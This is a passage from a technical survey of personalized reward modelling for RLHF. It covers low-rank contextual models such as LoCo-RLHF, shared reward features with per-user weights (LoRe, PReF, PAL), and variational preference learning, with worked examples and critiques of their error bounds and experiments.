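The first row matches the size of Lee and colleagues' main simulation. The second is closer to practice, since language models produce long feature vectors. Liu and colleagues list lengths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

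A pooled reward model with 4,096 features has 4,096 weights to learn. The rank-5 model has about five times as many, and the full matrix has fifty times as many. When there are far more features than facts, each extra hidden dimension adds roughly as many weights as another pooled model, and the number of facts the developer records has little effect on this.

### Simpler models as special cases

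Several of the models described so far are versions of this one with a particular choice of context.

| Model | User context | Θ |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | The constant 1 | A single row of feature weights |
| Reliability that depends on facts about the rater | Those facts | Rank 1 |
| Known groups | 1 in the position of the person's group, 0 elsewhere | One row per group |
| A separate reward for each person | 1 in the person's own position, 0 elsewhere | One row per person |

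The reliability model multiplies a shared reward b·φ by a rationality parameter β(c) = a·c. The product is cᵀ(abᵀ)φ, and abᵀ has rank 1, so a rank-1 model has the limits already described for a single β. The first term of the star example has this rank-1 form, with a negative β for the child. Modelling Ann and Ben, who agree about accuracy but disagree about length, requires a second dimension.

When the groups are known, each row of Θ is one group's reward. If Θ has low rank, the groups' rewards are different mixtures of a few shared ones, as Zhong and colleagues assume for their parties.

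If the context only identifies the person, each person has their own free weights on the hidden dimensions. LoRe uses this model, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe. A new user has no weights until they have made some comparisons. If the context instead contains facts about the person, the model can predict the preferences of someone who has never made a comparison.

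The drawback of using facts is that two people with the same recorded facts always get the same reward. In the earlier game, where a player scores by giving a random user the answer they prefer, a player who knows only c can score at most

E max(E[z | c], 1 − E[z | c]),

where E[z | c] is the average z among people with context c. Suppose half the population always prefers the detailed answer, half always prefers the short one, and a survey question identifies the right half 70% of the time. A common policy scores 0.5, a policy that uses the survey answer scores 0.7, and one that knows each person's taste scores 1. If the survey answer had nothing to do with taste, knowing it would be worth nothing. How well real facts predict real preferences is an empirical question, taken up later with the data on real raters.

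### Why a few dimensions might be enough

Lee and colleagues justify the low rank by citing work that, in their view, suggests a few hidden factors often govern how preferences vary. Some of that work is only loosely related. One of the papers is about low-rank updates for fine-tuning language models, not how people's preferences vary.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) derives an approximately low rank from a different assumption. In its model, each item has a few hidden features, and each user has an unknown preference function of those features. If these functions are smooth enough, a small set of standard functions can approximate all of them, and users then differ only in the weights they put on each one. The table of users' scores for items is therefore close to low-rank.

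Suppose each person has an ideal answer length m and likes an answer of length L less the further it is from the ideal:

−(L − m)² = −L² + 2mL − m².

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is a weighted sum of L and L², with weights that depend on the person. Two dimensions are enough for any number of people, even if they all have different ideal lengths. But the features have to include something like L², because a model whose only feature is L can represent only people who want the longest or shortest possible answer.

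The argument makes low rank plausible for people's preferences as a whole. LoCo-RLHF also assumes that a person's position on the hidden dimensions is a linear function of facts the developer has recorded, which does not follow from preferences being smooth. In the length example, the context would have to contain m or facts that determine it.

### Fitting the matrix

The usual logistic loss measures how well Θ predicts the comparisons. Without a limit on rank, minimising it is ordinary logistic regression whose inputs are the products of each fact with each feature gap. That problem is convex, so standard methods find the best fit. Limiting the rank makes it non-convex, and updating Θ directly with gradient steps would soon exceed the limit.

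Lee and colleagues avoid this by writing Θ = UVᵀ, where U has a row for each fact, V has a row for each feature, and both have r columns. Any such product has rank at most r. They then use a procedure called factored gradient descent:

1. Fit Θ by logistic regression with no limit on rank.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of the result and keep the r strongest dimensions. Split each strength evenly between U and V by multiplying both directions by its square root.
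3. Take a gradient step on U with V held fixed, then a step on V with the new U held fixed.
4. Repeat step 3 until the loss stops falling.

Suppose the current model gives a scientist a 30% chance of choosing the plasma answer, and the scientist chooses it. The prediction was too low by 0.7. The step on U moves the scientist's position on the hidden dimensions, Uᵀc, towards the plasma answer's position relative to the other answer's. The step on V moves the plasma answer towards the scientist relative to the other answer. Both changes are proportional to the error. Since U is shared, the step on it also changes the predictions for other people with similar facts.

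Multiplying U by 10 and dividing V by 10 leaves Θ unchanged but makes the gradients for the two parts very different in size. The procedure therefore adds a balancing penalty to the loss,

⅛ ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when U and V match in size. It still allows rotations of the hidden dimensions, which change U and V but no prediction. A developer therefore can't read a column of U as "the taste for complexity" just because the fit produced it.

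The fit gives a first estimate of the important directions, and a second stage refines it. Jun, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Bilinear Bandits with Low-rank Structure*, used a similar two-stage plan for a learner that repeatedly picks one item of each of two types and observes a reward. Lee and colleagues adapt the plan to a fixed set of comparisons. They re-express all contexts and features in terms of the estimated directions, which divides Θ into four blocks according to whether the person's direction and the answer's direction are each among the r kept.

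The block that pairs discarded user-context directions with discarded query-feature directions should be tiny, because it is roughly the product of two errors. If both sets of directions are off by 10%, it is about 1% of the size of the main block. Lee and colleagues set it to zero and fit the other three blocks, which together contain r(d_c + d_φ) − r² numbers, by logistic regression.

This second fit is convex and gives a measure of uncertainty for each reward, which the paper uses to build a pessimistic policy that avoids answers with uncertain rewards. (This policy matters most when users or queries differ from the training data, and is covered in the section on that case.) The theory assumes that each stage uses a separate part of the data, but the experiments used all the data in both stages because that worked best. The guarantees therefore do not strictly cover the version tested.

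### Choosing the rank

Nobody knows the true rank in advance. A higher rank always fits the training data at least as well, so the training loss alone can't settle the choice. Lee and colleagues fit the model at several ranks and pick the one that minimises a generalised information criterion:

average loss + 0.1 × (log n / n) × r(d_c + d_φ − r),

where n is the number of comparisons. The last factor is the number of free parameters. With 20 facts and 29 features, going from rank 3 to rank 4 raises it from 138 to 180. The fourth dimension must then lower the average loss by at least 0.029 if there are 1,000 comparisons, or by 0.004 if there are 10,000. More data therefore allow the criterion to accept weaker dimensions. The multiplier 0.1 is a judgement, which the authors carried over from their earlier work.

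In a simulation with a true rank of 3, the criterion selected the correct rank more often as the data grew, and reliably in large samples. All three dimensions had the same strength. Real preferences are more likely to have a few strong dimensions and many weak ones, in which case there is no true rank to find. The criterion would still be a reasonable way to decide how many dimensions the data can support.

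### What the error bound shows

Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits the error of the fit from the first stage. If Θ* is the true matrix and Θ̂ the estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Θ̂ − Θ*‖ ≤ C · √[ (s₁ / s_r) · r · log((d_c + d_φ)/δ) / n ].

Here s₁ and s_r are the strengths of the strongest and weakest hidden dimensions, and n is the number of comparisons used in the first stage. The theorem requires features of bounded size, data that vary in every combination of fact and feature, and a starting estimate fairly close to the truth.

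Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The size of the matrix seems to matter little, because it appears only inside a logarithm. With δ at 0.05, going from 20 facts and 29 features to 50 facts and 4,096 features raises the explicit part of the bound by only 28%.

That impression is misleading, because C is not really a constant. In the formal version of the theorem, C is divided by λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. This measures how much the products of facts and feature gaps vary in the direction in which they vary least. There are d_c × d_φ directions, and the smallest share of the variation can't exceed the average share. If contexts have length at most B_c and feature vectors have length at most B_φ, then

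λ_min ≤ 4 B_c² B_φ² / (d_c · d_φ).

With lengths held fixed, increasing the number of products from 580 to 204,800 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 353. Even in the best case for λ_min, the bound then grows with the full size of the matrix, which the low rank was meant to avoid.

Rescaling the facts and features does not solve the problem. If each has a variance of about 1, λ_min can stay near 1, but the vectors still get longer as entries are added. Their lengths multiply the formal bound and also determine another term in its denominator, the smallest slope the logistic curve could have at any reward gap the assumptions allow. The slope falls from 0.105 at a gap of 2 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10.

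An error in Θ matters only if it changes the predicted rewards. For evenly spread features of fixed length, the formal bound implies a typical error in predicted reward gaps of order √(d_c · d_φ · r · log(d_c + d_φ) / n). Logistic regression with no limit on rank achieves about √(d_c · d_φ / n), so Theorem 1 doesn't show that low rank helps. The weakness is in the proof, which adds up the largest possible effect of each comparison's noise as though all the effects pointed the same way.

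Sharper results do show a benefit from low rank. *Generalized High-Dimensional Trace Regression via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Fan, Gong and Zhu, 2017) studies a family of models that includes this one, and obtains a squared error of order r × max(d_c, d_φ) / n when the inputs are well spread. With 50 facts, 4,096 features and rank 5, that is 20,480/n, compared with 204,800/n for the full matrix. By this estimate, the low rank reduces the data needed by roughly a factor of ten, similar to the reduction in the number of parameters.

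A more practical difficulty is that the starting estimate must be within a multiple of √s_r of the truth, and in the formal version closer still when λ_min is small. Lee and colleagues start from the fit with no limit on rank, which they note is close enough when the sample is large. But with 50 facts and 4,096 features, that fit has 204,800 coefficients. When there are fewer comparisons than coefficients, logistic regression can usually reproduce every choice by making the coefficients ever larger, so there is no finite best fit to start from. Even Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons, barely exceeds that number. The guarantee therefore applies only when there is nearly enough data to fit the model without limiting its rank.

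Fan, Gong and Zhu's own method minimises the loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths s₁ + s₂ + …, known as the nuclear norm. This problem is convex, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer. The penalty shrinks weak dimensions to exactly zero, so the developer chooses the weight of the penalty instead of the rank. However, it also shrinks the strong dimensions, and every step works with the full matrix. A developer could use the result as the starting estimate for factored gradient descent.

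### Tests on simulated raters

Lee and colleagues measure success by the sub-optimality gap, the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the learned one. They compare their method, LoCo-RLHF, with two policies based on the full matrix. One picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, and the other is cautious in the same way as their method. Each test uses up to 10,000 simulated comparisons and averages 20 runs.

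Any advantage LoCo-RLHF has over the simpler policy could come from its low rank or its caution. The first version of *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) separates the two in a test with 30 facts, 39 features, a true rank of 3 and comparisons spread evenly over 20 possible answers. Caution gave no benefit in this test, and the cautious full-matrix policy did slightly worse than the simpler one. LoCo-RLHF beat both by a clear margin, so its advantage came from the low rank.

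The experiments also varied the true rank, using 20 facts, 29 features and data in which most comparisons involved the same two answers. LoCo-RLHF had the smallest gap at ranks 1, 3 and 5. Its gap was almost zero at rank 1, and its lead over the other policies shrank as the rank rose.

One would expect the lead to shrink given the number of parameters, though fewer of them matter than it first appears. Twenty of the 29 features depend only on the query, so they are identical for both answers and cancel, leaving nine. The full matrix then has 180 parameters that can affect a choice, compared with 28 for a matrix of rank 1, 78 for rank 3 and 120 for rank 5. Because the 20 query features never differ between the two answers, λ_min is zero and the formal bound is infinite. The method still works because the part of Θ it can't learn never affects which answer is best.

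In the revised paper, the method for generating the rank-3 matrix gives its hidden dimensions strengths of about 6.0, 0.65 and 0.04. The first dimension accounts for 99% of the sum of squared strengths, and the third would hardly ever change a choice, so this is in effect a rank-1 problem with a small correction. The first version of the paper used equal strengths, which is a harder and more informative test, and found the same pattern across ranks 1, 3 and 5.

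None of these tests includes a pooled reward model. The simulated facts are symmetric around zero and have no constant entry, so each answer's reward averages zero over the population and a pooled model would have no shared preference to learn. Real raters agree about a great deal, as the Reddit summaries show, so a developer would want to know how much the facts add to a good pooled model, which a comparison with an unrestricted matrix does not measure.

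### The PersonalLLM test

The revised paper adds a test on PersonalLLM, which it describes as a real-world dataset. The prompts and answers are real, but the users are again simulated. Lee and colleagues drew each user's context from a uniform distribution and used the ten reward models' standardised scores as the query-answer features. They then built a low-rank Θ the same way as in the simulations, picked two of the eight answers to each training prompt, and generated a choice between them from the Bradley-Terry model.

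LoCo-RLHF again had a smaller sub-optimality gap than both full-matrix policies at every rank tested. Unlike the simulations, this test used features that vary and overlap as real reward-model scores do. It shows that the method can handle such features when the rest of the model is exactly right. Because the contexts are random and the low rank is again built in, the test provides no evidence that facts about people shape their preferences in this way. The ten scores are also compact summaries of quality, unlike the thousands of raw features that motivated the method.

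A further test added irrelevant noise features to the ten scores. LoCo-RLHF's performance stayed stable, while the full-matrix policies got worse. With 20 facts, for example, each noise feature adds 20 coefficients to a full matrix but only three to a rank-3 one, which makes the rank-3 matrix less able to fit the noise. This matters in practice because most of the 4,096 numbers from a language model's last layer may be unrelated to how people differ. But the full-matrix policies had no protection against irrelevant features. A standard penalty on large coefficients would also limit the damage, and the test doesn't show how much better a low-rank matrix would do than a full matrix with that penalty.

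The largest problem with reported running times had 100 facts and 50 features. A test with real people would need recorded facts and choices from the same raters, which PRISM provides. It would also need a pooled model for comparison.

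## Shared reward features weighted differently for each user

A context model treats two people with the same recorded facts as identical, and many systems record no facts about people. A developer can instead use only the raters' choices, learning a small set of shared reward features from everyone's comparisons. Each feature scores some quality of an answer. Each person then gets their own user weights, which set how much each feature counts for that person.

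Three teams proposed this model independently in 2025. Bose and colleagues call it LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling, Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call it PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. The versions differ in how they learn the features and what values the weights can take.

### From a table of items to a function

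The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which predicts how people would rank films or products they have not yet compared. Each person has compared only a few pairs, so most of the table P of everyone's rewards for every item is unknown. Collaborative ranking assumes that P has low rank, as the reward table for PersonalLLM's simulated users does by construction, and factorises it:

P = W R.

W has a row of weights for each person, and R has a column of feature scores for each item. With 1,000 people, 10,000 films and five features, P has 10 million entries, but W and R together have only 55,000. One person's comparisons improve the scores of the films they compared, which improves predictions for everyone else.

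For a language model, an item is a query together with an answer. Bose and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so no table could have a column for each. They replace R with a function f(x, y) that computes the shared reward features of any answer, including one that nobody has seen before. Person u's reward is then

r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y),

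where w_u is the vector of that person's weights.

### Training and adaptation

LoRe takes the 4,096 query-answer features φ(x, y) from an existing, frozen reward model and learns a matrix A that reduces them to a few shared reward features, f(x, y) = A φ(x, y). With five shared features and 643 raters, LoRe learns 20,480 numbers in A and 3,215 user weights. The team chose the number of features, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. Barreto and colleagues instead retrain a whole language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, after replacing its final layer with one output for each shared feature.

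Both methods learn the features and the raters' weights together by minimising the usual logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(w_u · [f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected)]).

The formula in Barreto and colleagues' paper omits σ. This must be a slip, because the paper derives the loss from the Bradley-Terry model, and without σ the expression inside the logarithm can be negative. LoRe averages the loss over each rater's comparisons and then sums these averages, so a rater with 200 comparisons counts no more than one with 10.

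Training on each comparison updates both the weights of the rater who made it and the features that all raters share. If all raters had the same weights, a single feature would be enough. Additional features improve the fit only where raters' choices differ, so the learned features tend to capture qualities that people disagree about. Nobody has to name these qualities in advance, and raters don't have to explain their choices.

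Adapting to an unseen user is much simpler. The developer freezes f, collects a few comparisons from the user and minimises the same loss over w_u alone. With f frozen, the feature gaps are constants, so this is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem with one coefficient for each shared feature.

Suppose there are two shared features, detail and warmth, and a new user makes three comparisons.

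| Comparison | Detail, chosen minus rejected | Warmth, chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

With both weights at zero, the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target of 1. A gradient step therefore adds each row to the weights, multiplied by 0.5 and the step size. The rows add up to (2, −2), so the weight on detail rises and the weight on warmth falls by the same amount.

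Further steps move the weights further in the same direction. Weights of (1, −1) give the three choices probabilities of 88%, 73% and 73%, and weights of (10, −10) make all three practically certain. There is no finite best fit, as with a full matrix fitted to too few comparisons.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, (β/2)‖w‖², to the total loss. With β = 1, the best weights are 0.59 for detail and −0.59 for warmth. The model now gives the three choices probabilities of 77%, 64% and 64%. It can also predict a choice the user has never faced. If one answer is 1 unit more detailed than another but 2 units warmer, the reward gap is 0.59 − 1.18 = −0.59, so the model predicts a 36% chance that the user will choose the more detailed, warmer answer.

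### Free weights or shares

Barreto and colleagues let the weights take any value. LoRe requires them to be shares, meaning that none can be negative and they must add up to 1. The model can then represent someone who ignores warmth, but to represent someone who dislikes it, the model needs a feature that rises as warmth falls. The next table shows fits to the same three comparisons with free weights, with shares of the two original features, and with shares of those two plus a third feature, reserve, which is the negative of warmth. The last column gives the chance of choosing the more detailed but much warmer answer from the new pair.

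| Model | Fitted weights | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights with penalty | Detail 0.59, warmth −0.59 | 77% | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| Shares of two features | Detail 1, warmth 0 | 73% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Shares of three features | Detail 0.5, warmth 0, reserve 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 62% | 38% |

With only two features, the shares predict the wrong choice for the new pair. Adding the third feature corrects the prediction, and LoRe can learn such a feature if enough raters dislike warmth. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe the restriction as slight. In principle, one extra feature is always enough to replace free weights of limited size, just as a large enough triangle can enclose any bounded region of a plane. But the features at the triangle's corners may be odd mixtures of qualities.

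Using shares also keeps a user's weights from growing without limit, so LoRe can fit them from one or two comparisons without a penalty on large weights.

### PReF's starting point and choice of questions

Adaptation is a convex problem, but learning the features and weights together is not, and training from random starting values can give quite different models from the same data. Shenfeld and colleagues address this in two steps.

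1. Make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. Enter 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Take the singular value decomposition of this table and use its strongest dimensions as starting values for the weights and features.
2. Improve both by minimising the logistic loss, with a penalty on large user weights.

The table of ones and zeros is a noisy version of the table of choice probabilities, but its strongest dimensions still reflect the main ways raters differ. In tests with ten random seeds, leaving out the first step made the results vary much more from run to run, especially for new users. Leaving out the penalty also made the results less stable.

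The penalty is needed because the split between weights and features is not unique, just as with U and V in the context model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that one or the other tended to become very large, which hurt performance. A penalty on the weights alone doesn't fix the scale, because it can always be reduced by shrinking the weights and enlarging the features. It presumably works because training starts from sensible values and stops before the features grow much.

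The first step works best when several raters judge the same pairs. PRISM has no such overlap, so the team added simulated judgements until each prompt had 50. Their description of learning without overlap as ill-posed seems too strong, since LoRe learns from PRISM's original comparisons. A function that gives similar answers similar scores can connect raters who never judged the same pair, though less strongly than shared pairs would.

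During adaptation, after each of the user's choices, PReF finds the direction in which the user's weights are least certain and presents two answers whose features differ in that direction. In the worked example, the three comparisons give the least information about the sum of the two weights, so the next comparison should pair a detailed, warm answer with a brief, reserved one. The user's choice will show whether their taste for detail outweighs their dislike of warmth. In the team's experiments, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

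Shenfeld and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe the learned features by looking at the answers that scored highest and lowest on each. On data from simulated users, the descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match tastes the team had given those users. But a different mixture of the same features could fit the users' choices equally well and receive different descriptions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tries to make LoRe's features easier to interpret by separating what users have in common from how they differ.

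### Ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older idea from psychology, the ideal point, which is a person's preferred position in a space of possible answers. The closer an answer is to that point, the more the person likes it. PAL learns a few prototype positions from all raters and places each person at a weighted average of them. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Adapting to a new user requires fitting only these weights.

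The earlier example of people with different ideal answer lengths is the one-dimensional case. In more dimensions, the squared distance also reduces to a feature that counts equally for everyone plus a sum of features with personal weights, so PAL is close to a model with shared reward features. In PAL's second version, a person's preferred direction depends on the query. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

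Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, so it always lies between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't generalise to users whose tastes lie outside that region. For example, if the ideal answer length for every prototype is between 100 and 500 words, no weights can represent a user who wants 20-word answers.

PAL predicted over 90% of unseen users' choices on a modified version of the Reddit summary data, after ten comparisons from each user. In that version, the workers' own choices are replaced with simulated ones, in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. The result shows that PAL can distinguish two opposite preferences from a few comparisons, which is much easier than predicting what real workers chose.

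### Personal changes inside the network

All these methods give a person new weights on fixed features. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, instead let each person change how the network computes its score. They build on low-rank adapters, a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. An adapter leaves a matrix of network parameters as it is and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices. For person u, the change is

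ΔΘ_u = B W_u,

where B is shared by everyone and W_u is personal. B determines which directions of change are available, and W_u determines how the person uses them.

This is more flexible, because one person's reward can depend on a quality of the answer that no shared feature measures. But W_u has far more entries than a vector of user weights, with 32,768 at rank 8 for a network matrix with 4,096 columns. Fitting it is also no longer a convex problem, so the method suits raters with many comparisons better than new users with only a few. On the Reddit summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of choices with the Llama-3 8B model, a small gain over the best earlier method's 73.25% given how many parameters it adds.

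### Uncertainty about a user

Logistic regression returns a single set of weights for a user even when it has only three comparisons, which are too few to determine the person's tastes very precisely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a bell curve in a shared space of preferences, with a centre and a spread that captures this uncertainty.

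1. A network turns each of the user's past comparisons into its own bell curve.
2. The method multiplies these curves together. More certain comparisons count for more, and each additional comparison makes the result narrower. In one dimension, a curve centred at 0 with variance 1 and another centred at 4 with variance 3 combine into a curve centred at 1 with variance 0.75.
3. Each shared reward feature has its own bell curve in the same space. The closer it is to the user's curve in centre and spread, the more weight that feature gets. The weights are again shares.

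The method represents uncertainty about the user's position in the space, but it still produces a single set of weights for each user rather than a range of possible weights.

A second device makes predictions more cautious when the features disagree. Let m be the weighted average of the feature gaps between two answers and v their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

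Suppose a user puts half their weight on each of two features, with gaps of 3 and −1. Then m is 1 and v is 4, and accounting for v lowers the predicted probability from 73% to 65%. But v measures how much the features disagree, and does not directly depend on how much data there is about the user. A user whose tastes really are evenly split gets the same cautious prediction after 1,000 comparisons as after three.

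On PRISM, the method's average calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled reward model. In one of two tests on the Reddit summaries, its error was slightly higher than the pooled model's. These tests don't compare the method with an otherwise identical one that ignores uncertainty, so the improvement on PRISM may come partly from using personal weights.

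The method is also fast for new users. The network infers a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, whereas LoRe, PAL and PReF take between 83 and 114 milliseconds to fit them. (Both figures exclude the time the language model needs to process the comparisons.)

### The link to user context

The context model from the previous section has the same structure. With Θ = UVᵀ, its reward is

cᵀ U Vᵀ φ(x, y) = (Uᵀc) · (Vᵀφ(x, y)).

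Vᵀφ(x, y) is a set of shared reward features, like LoRe's A φ(x, y), and Uᵀc is a set of user weights. The only difference is that a context model calculates the weights from known facts, while LoRe and similar methods fit them to the user's choices.

This is why a context model can serve a new user immediately, while free weights need some comparisons from that user first. It is also why adding people to a context model doesn't add parameters. With 50 facts and five dimensions, U has 250 entries, whereas free weights for the 3,603 raters in Community Alignment would take 18,015 numbers. But free weights can capture tastes that the facts miss. In the earlier example, the survey question identified people's taste for detailed or short answers only 70% of the time. A single comparison between a detailed and a short answer would identify it every time, because those people never chose against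 their taste.

A developer with both kinds of data doesn't have to pick one. The penalty in the worked example pulls a new user's weights towards zero, and it could pull them towards Uᵀc instead:

(β/2)‖w_u − Uᵀc‖².

A user who has made no comparisons would get the weights predicted from the facts about them. As they make more comparisons, their own choices would matter more. Without any facts, the natural starting point is a typical rater. PAL can use the raters' average weights for someone who has made no comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the starting weights instead. It repeatedly adapts the current starting weights to a rater, measures how well the adapted weights work, and adjusts both the starting weights and the shared features so that one or a few gradient steps are enough to adapt to a rater.

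### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested how well the learned features transfer to new people, using the simulated users described earlier, each of whom likes or dislikes 13 properties of an answer. Some are simple, such as average word length or the share of characters that are punctuation. Others depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the query. The model was not given these properties and had to learn features from the users' choices.

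The standard test trained the model on choices from 60 simulated raters and evaluated it on 500 unseen users. Each person had a 70% chance of liking each property, independently of the others, so two people disagreed about a given property 42% of the time. The model learned 32 shared features and then fitted each new user's weights from a few comparisons.

| Comparisons from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
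|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of choices without any comparisons from the user. Ten comparisons were enough for the personal model to do clearly better, but with five or fewer it did worse. A better starting point, such as the raters' average weights, might avoid this early loss. The figure for 30 comparisons is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

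The number of learned features also mattered. With 32 or more, accuracy barely fell when Barreto and colleagues made the population more divided, and it kept rising slightly as users supplied more comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features on PRISM with simulated judgements added. The two results are compatible because Barreto and colleagues gave their users 13 independent tastes, too many for six features to represent. The right number depends on the population, and neither experiment shows what it is for real people.

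The team also tried a simpler alternative, training an ordinary pooled reward model and then refitting only its last layer for each new user. With ten comparisons per user, this correctly predicted 62.9% of choices, almost the same as the pooled model without adaptation. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters fail to capture how people differ.

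The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The last layer has 1,024 weights, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, and ten comparisons are very few for fitting that many. LoRe also starts from the features of a frozen reward model, but it uses choices labelled by rater to reduce them to a few dimensions before any new user arrives. In its own tests, LoRe predicts unseen users' choices better than a pooled model does, so the frozen features must contain some information about how people differ. Much of the benefit of training on many raters may therefore come from learning which few directions matter. One could test this by using choices labelled by rater to reduce the pooled model's 1,024 features to 32, then repeating the comparison.

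Another result shows the value of learning the shared reward features in advance. Following a method from Park and colleagues, the team froze the language model and trained a small network on top of it together with the new users' weights. This approach predicted only 52% to 55% of choices with ten comparisons from each user, and 56% to 57% with 100.

In all these tests, the simulated users' preferences are exact weighted sums of a few properties, as the model assumes. The tests that use existing reward models as users are harder for the method, because nobody designed those reward models to share a few features. The team trained on all but one of the reward models, adapted to the one left out using 50 comparisons, and repeated this for each reward model in turn. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and the refitted last layer, even though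 it had learned its features from only seven or nine raters.

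## User preferences inferred from past choices or written descriptions

A model with shared reward features describes each user only by a short list of weights, which some researchers consider too rigid. One person may want brief answers about code and long ones about history, and another may want the reverse. A weighted sum can represent both people only if brevity on coding questions and brevity on history questions are separate features. If people's tastes for five qualities varied independently across ten topics, the model would need 50 features.

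Another approach is to train a neural network to predict how a user would judge a new answer, given the user's past choices or a written description of the user. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is what the model has inferred about the user. z can be a vector, a paragraph of text or a change to the network itself.

### A hidden vector for each user

Much of this work starts from variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its hidden vector, z, has 512 entries in the version built on GPT-2.

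1. A language model turns the answers in each of the user's past comparisons into vectors.
2. An encoder network combines these vectors and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z. Together they define a bell curve over the kinds of user who might have made those choices.
3. The method draws one z at random from the bell curve.
4. The reward model takes this z along with a new query and answer, and outputs a score.

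Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) − β · KL(q(z | history) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over users, comparisons and draws of z. Here q is the encoder's bell curve for the user, and p is a single bell curve for the whole population, usually with mean 0 and variance 1.

The log-probability is high when z helps to predict the user's choices. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p. For an entry of z with mean m and variance s², it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). This is zero for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, when the entry carries no information about the user. It is 2.3 for a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. A more specific z therefore improves the objective only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the KL penalty. The penalty also keeps users' vectors in the region that p covers, so developers can train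 a personal policy on random draws from p.

In the language experiments, however, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and to zero on the other. With β at zero, nothing stops the encoder from shrinking the variances, so the width of the bell curve is a poor measure of how much information the model has about a user.

The main tests used simulated users built from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores. In the two-type version, one type always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the types agreed, so a pooled reward model could do no better than about 50%. Given eight past choices from each user, their method correctly predicted 74.8% of choices using GPT-2 and 76.4% using Llama 2. A four-type version adds users who care only about truthfulness or only about following instructions. In that version, the method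 correctly predicted 61.5% of choices and the pooled model 53.5%.

In the two-type test, a single past choice reveals the user's type, because the choices came from a fixed pool of comparisons (100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2) and the two types disagree on all of them. This makes the test easier, since an encoder could succeed by memorising which type picks which answer in each pair, without learning to recognise helpfulness or honesty in general.

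Poddar and colleagues also correct for differences between users in the scale of learned rewards. They replace an answer's reward with the average probability that this user would prefer it to other answers, which is a Borda count for one person. The result lies between 0 and 1 for every user. This improved policies in simulated robot tasks, but it doesn't measure who cares more.

### When the vector carries no information

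Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder in variational preference learning often gives every user the same bell curve, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward model then predicts choices from the query and answers alone, like a pooled model. In the four-type test, variational preference learning collapsed at every value of β they tried. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, compared with 57.1% for the pooled model.

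In the two-type test, some values of β prevented collapse, so the vector varied between users, but accuracy was only 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the pooled model. This version of the data presumably keeps some pairs on which the types agree, since the pooled model does better than 50%.

Kim and Kim's explanation is that z is noisy early in training, while the query and answers already predict many choices, so the reward model learns to ignore z. The encoder then gets little signal to improve, and the penalty pulls its output back towards p.

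Kim and Kim diagnosed collapse by reversing every choice in a user's history, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. On a simple dataset about pets, a working encoder gave the two users means of opposite sign, while a collapsed one gave them the same mean. They then trained the encoder with a penalty that applied unless opposite users got opposite means and equal variances. They also allowed more complicated distributions than a bell curve and let the reward model adjust how much weight it gave z. The full method correctly predicted 61.6% of choices in the four-type test and 63.3% in the two-type test.

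If all of a user's choices are reversed, a model with freely weighted features, such as logistic regression, automatically reverses all of that user's weights. The more flexible network needs an extra penalty to learn this symmetry.

### Example choices in the model's input

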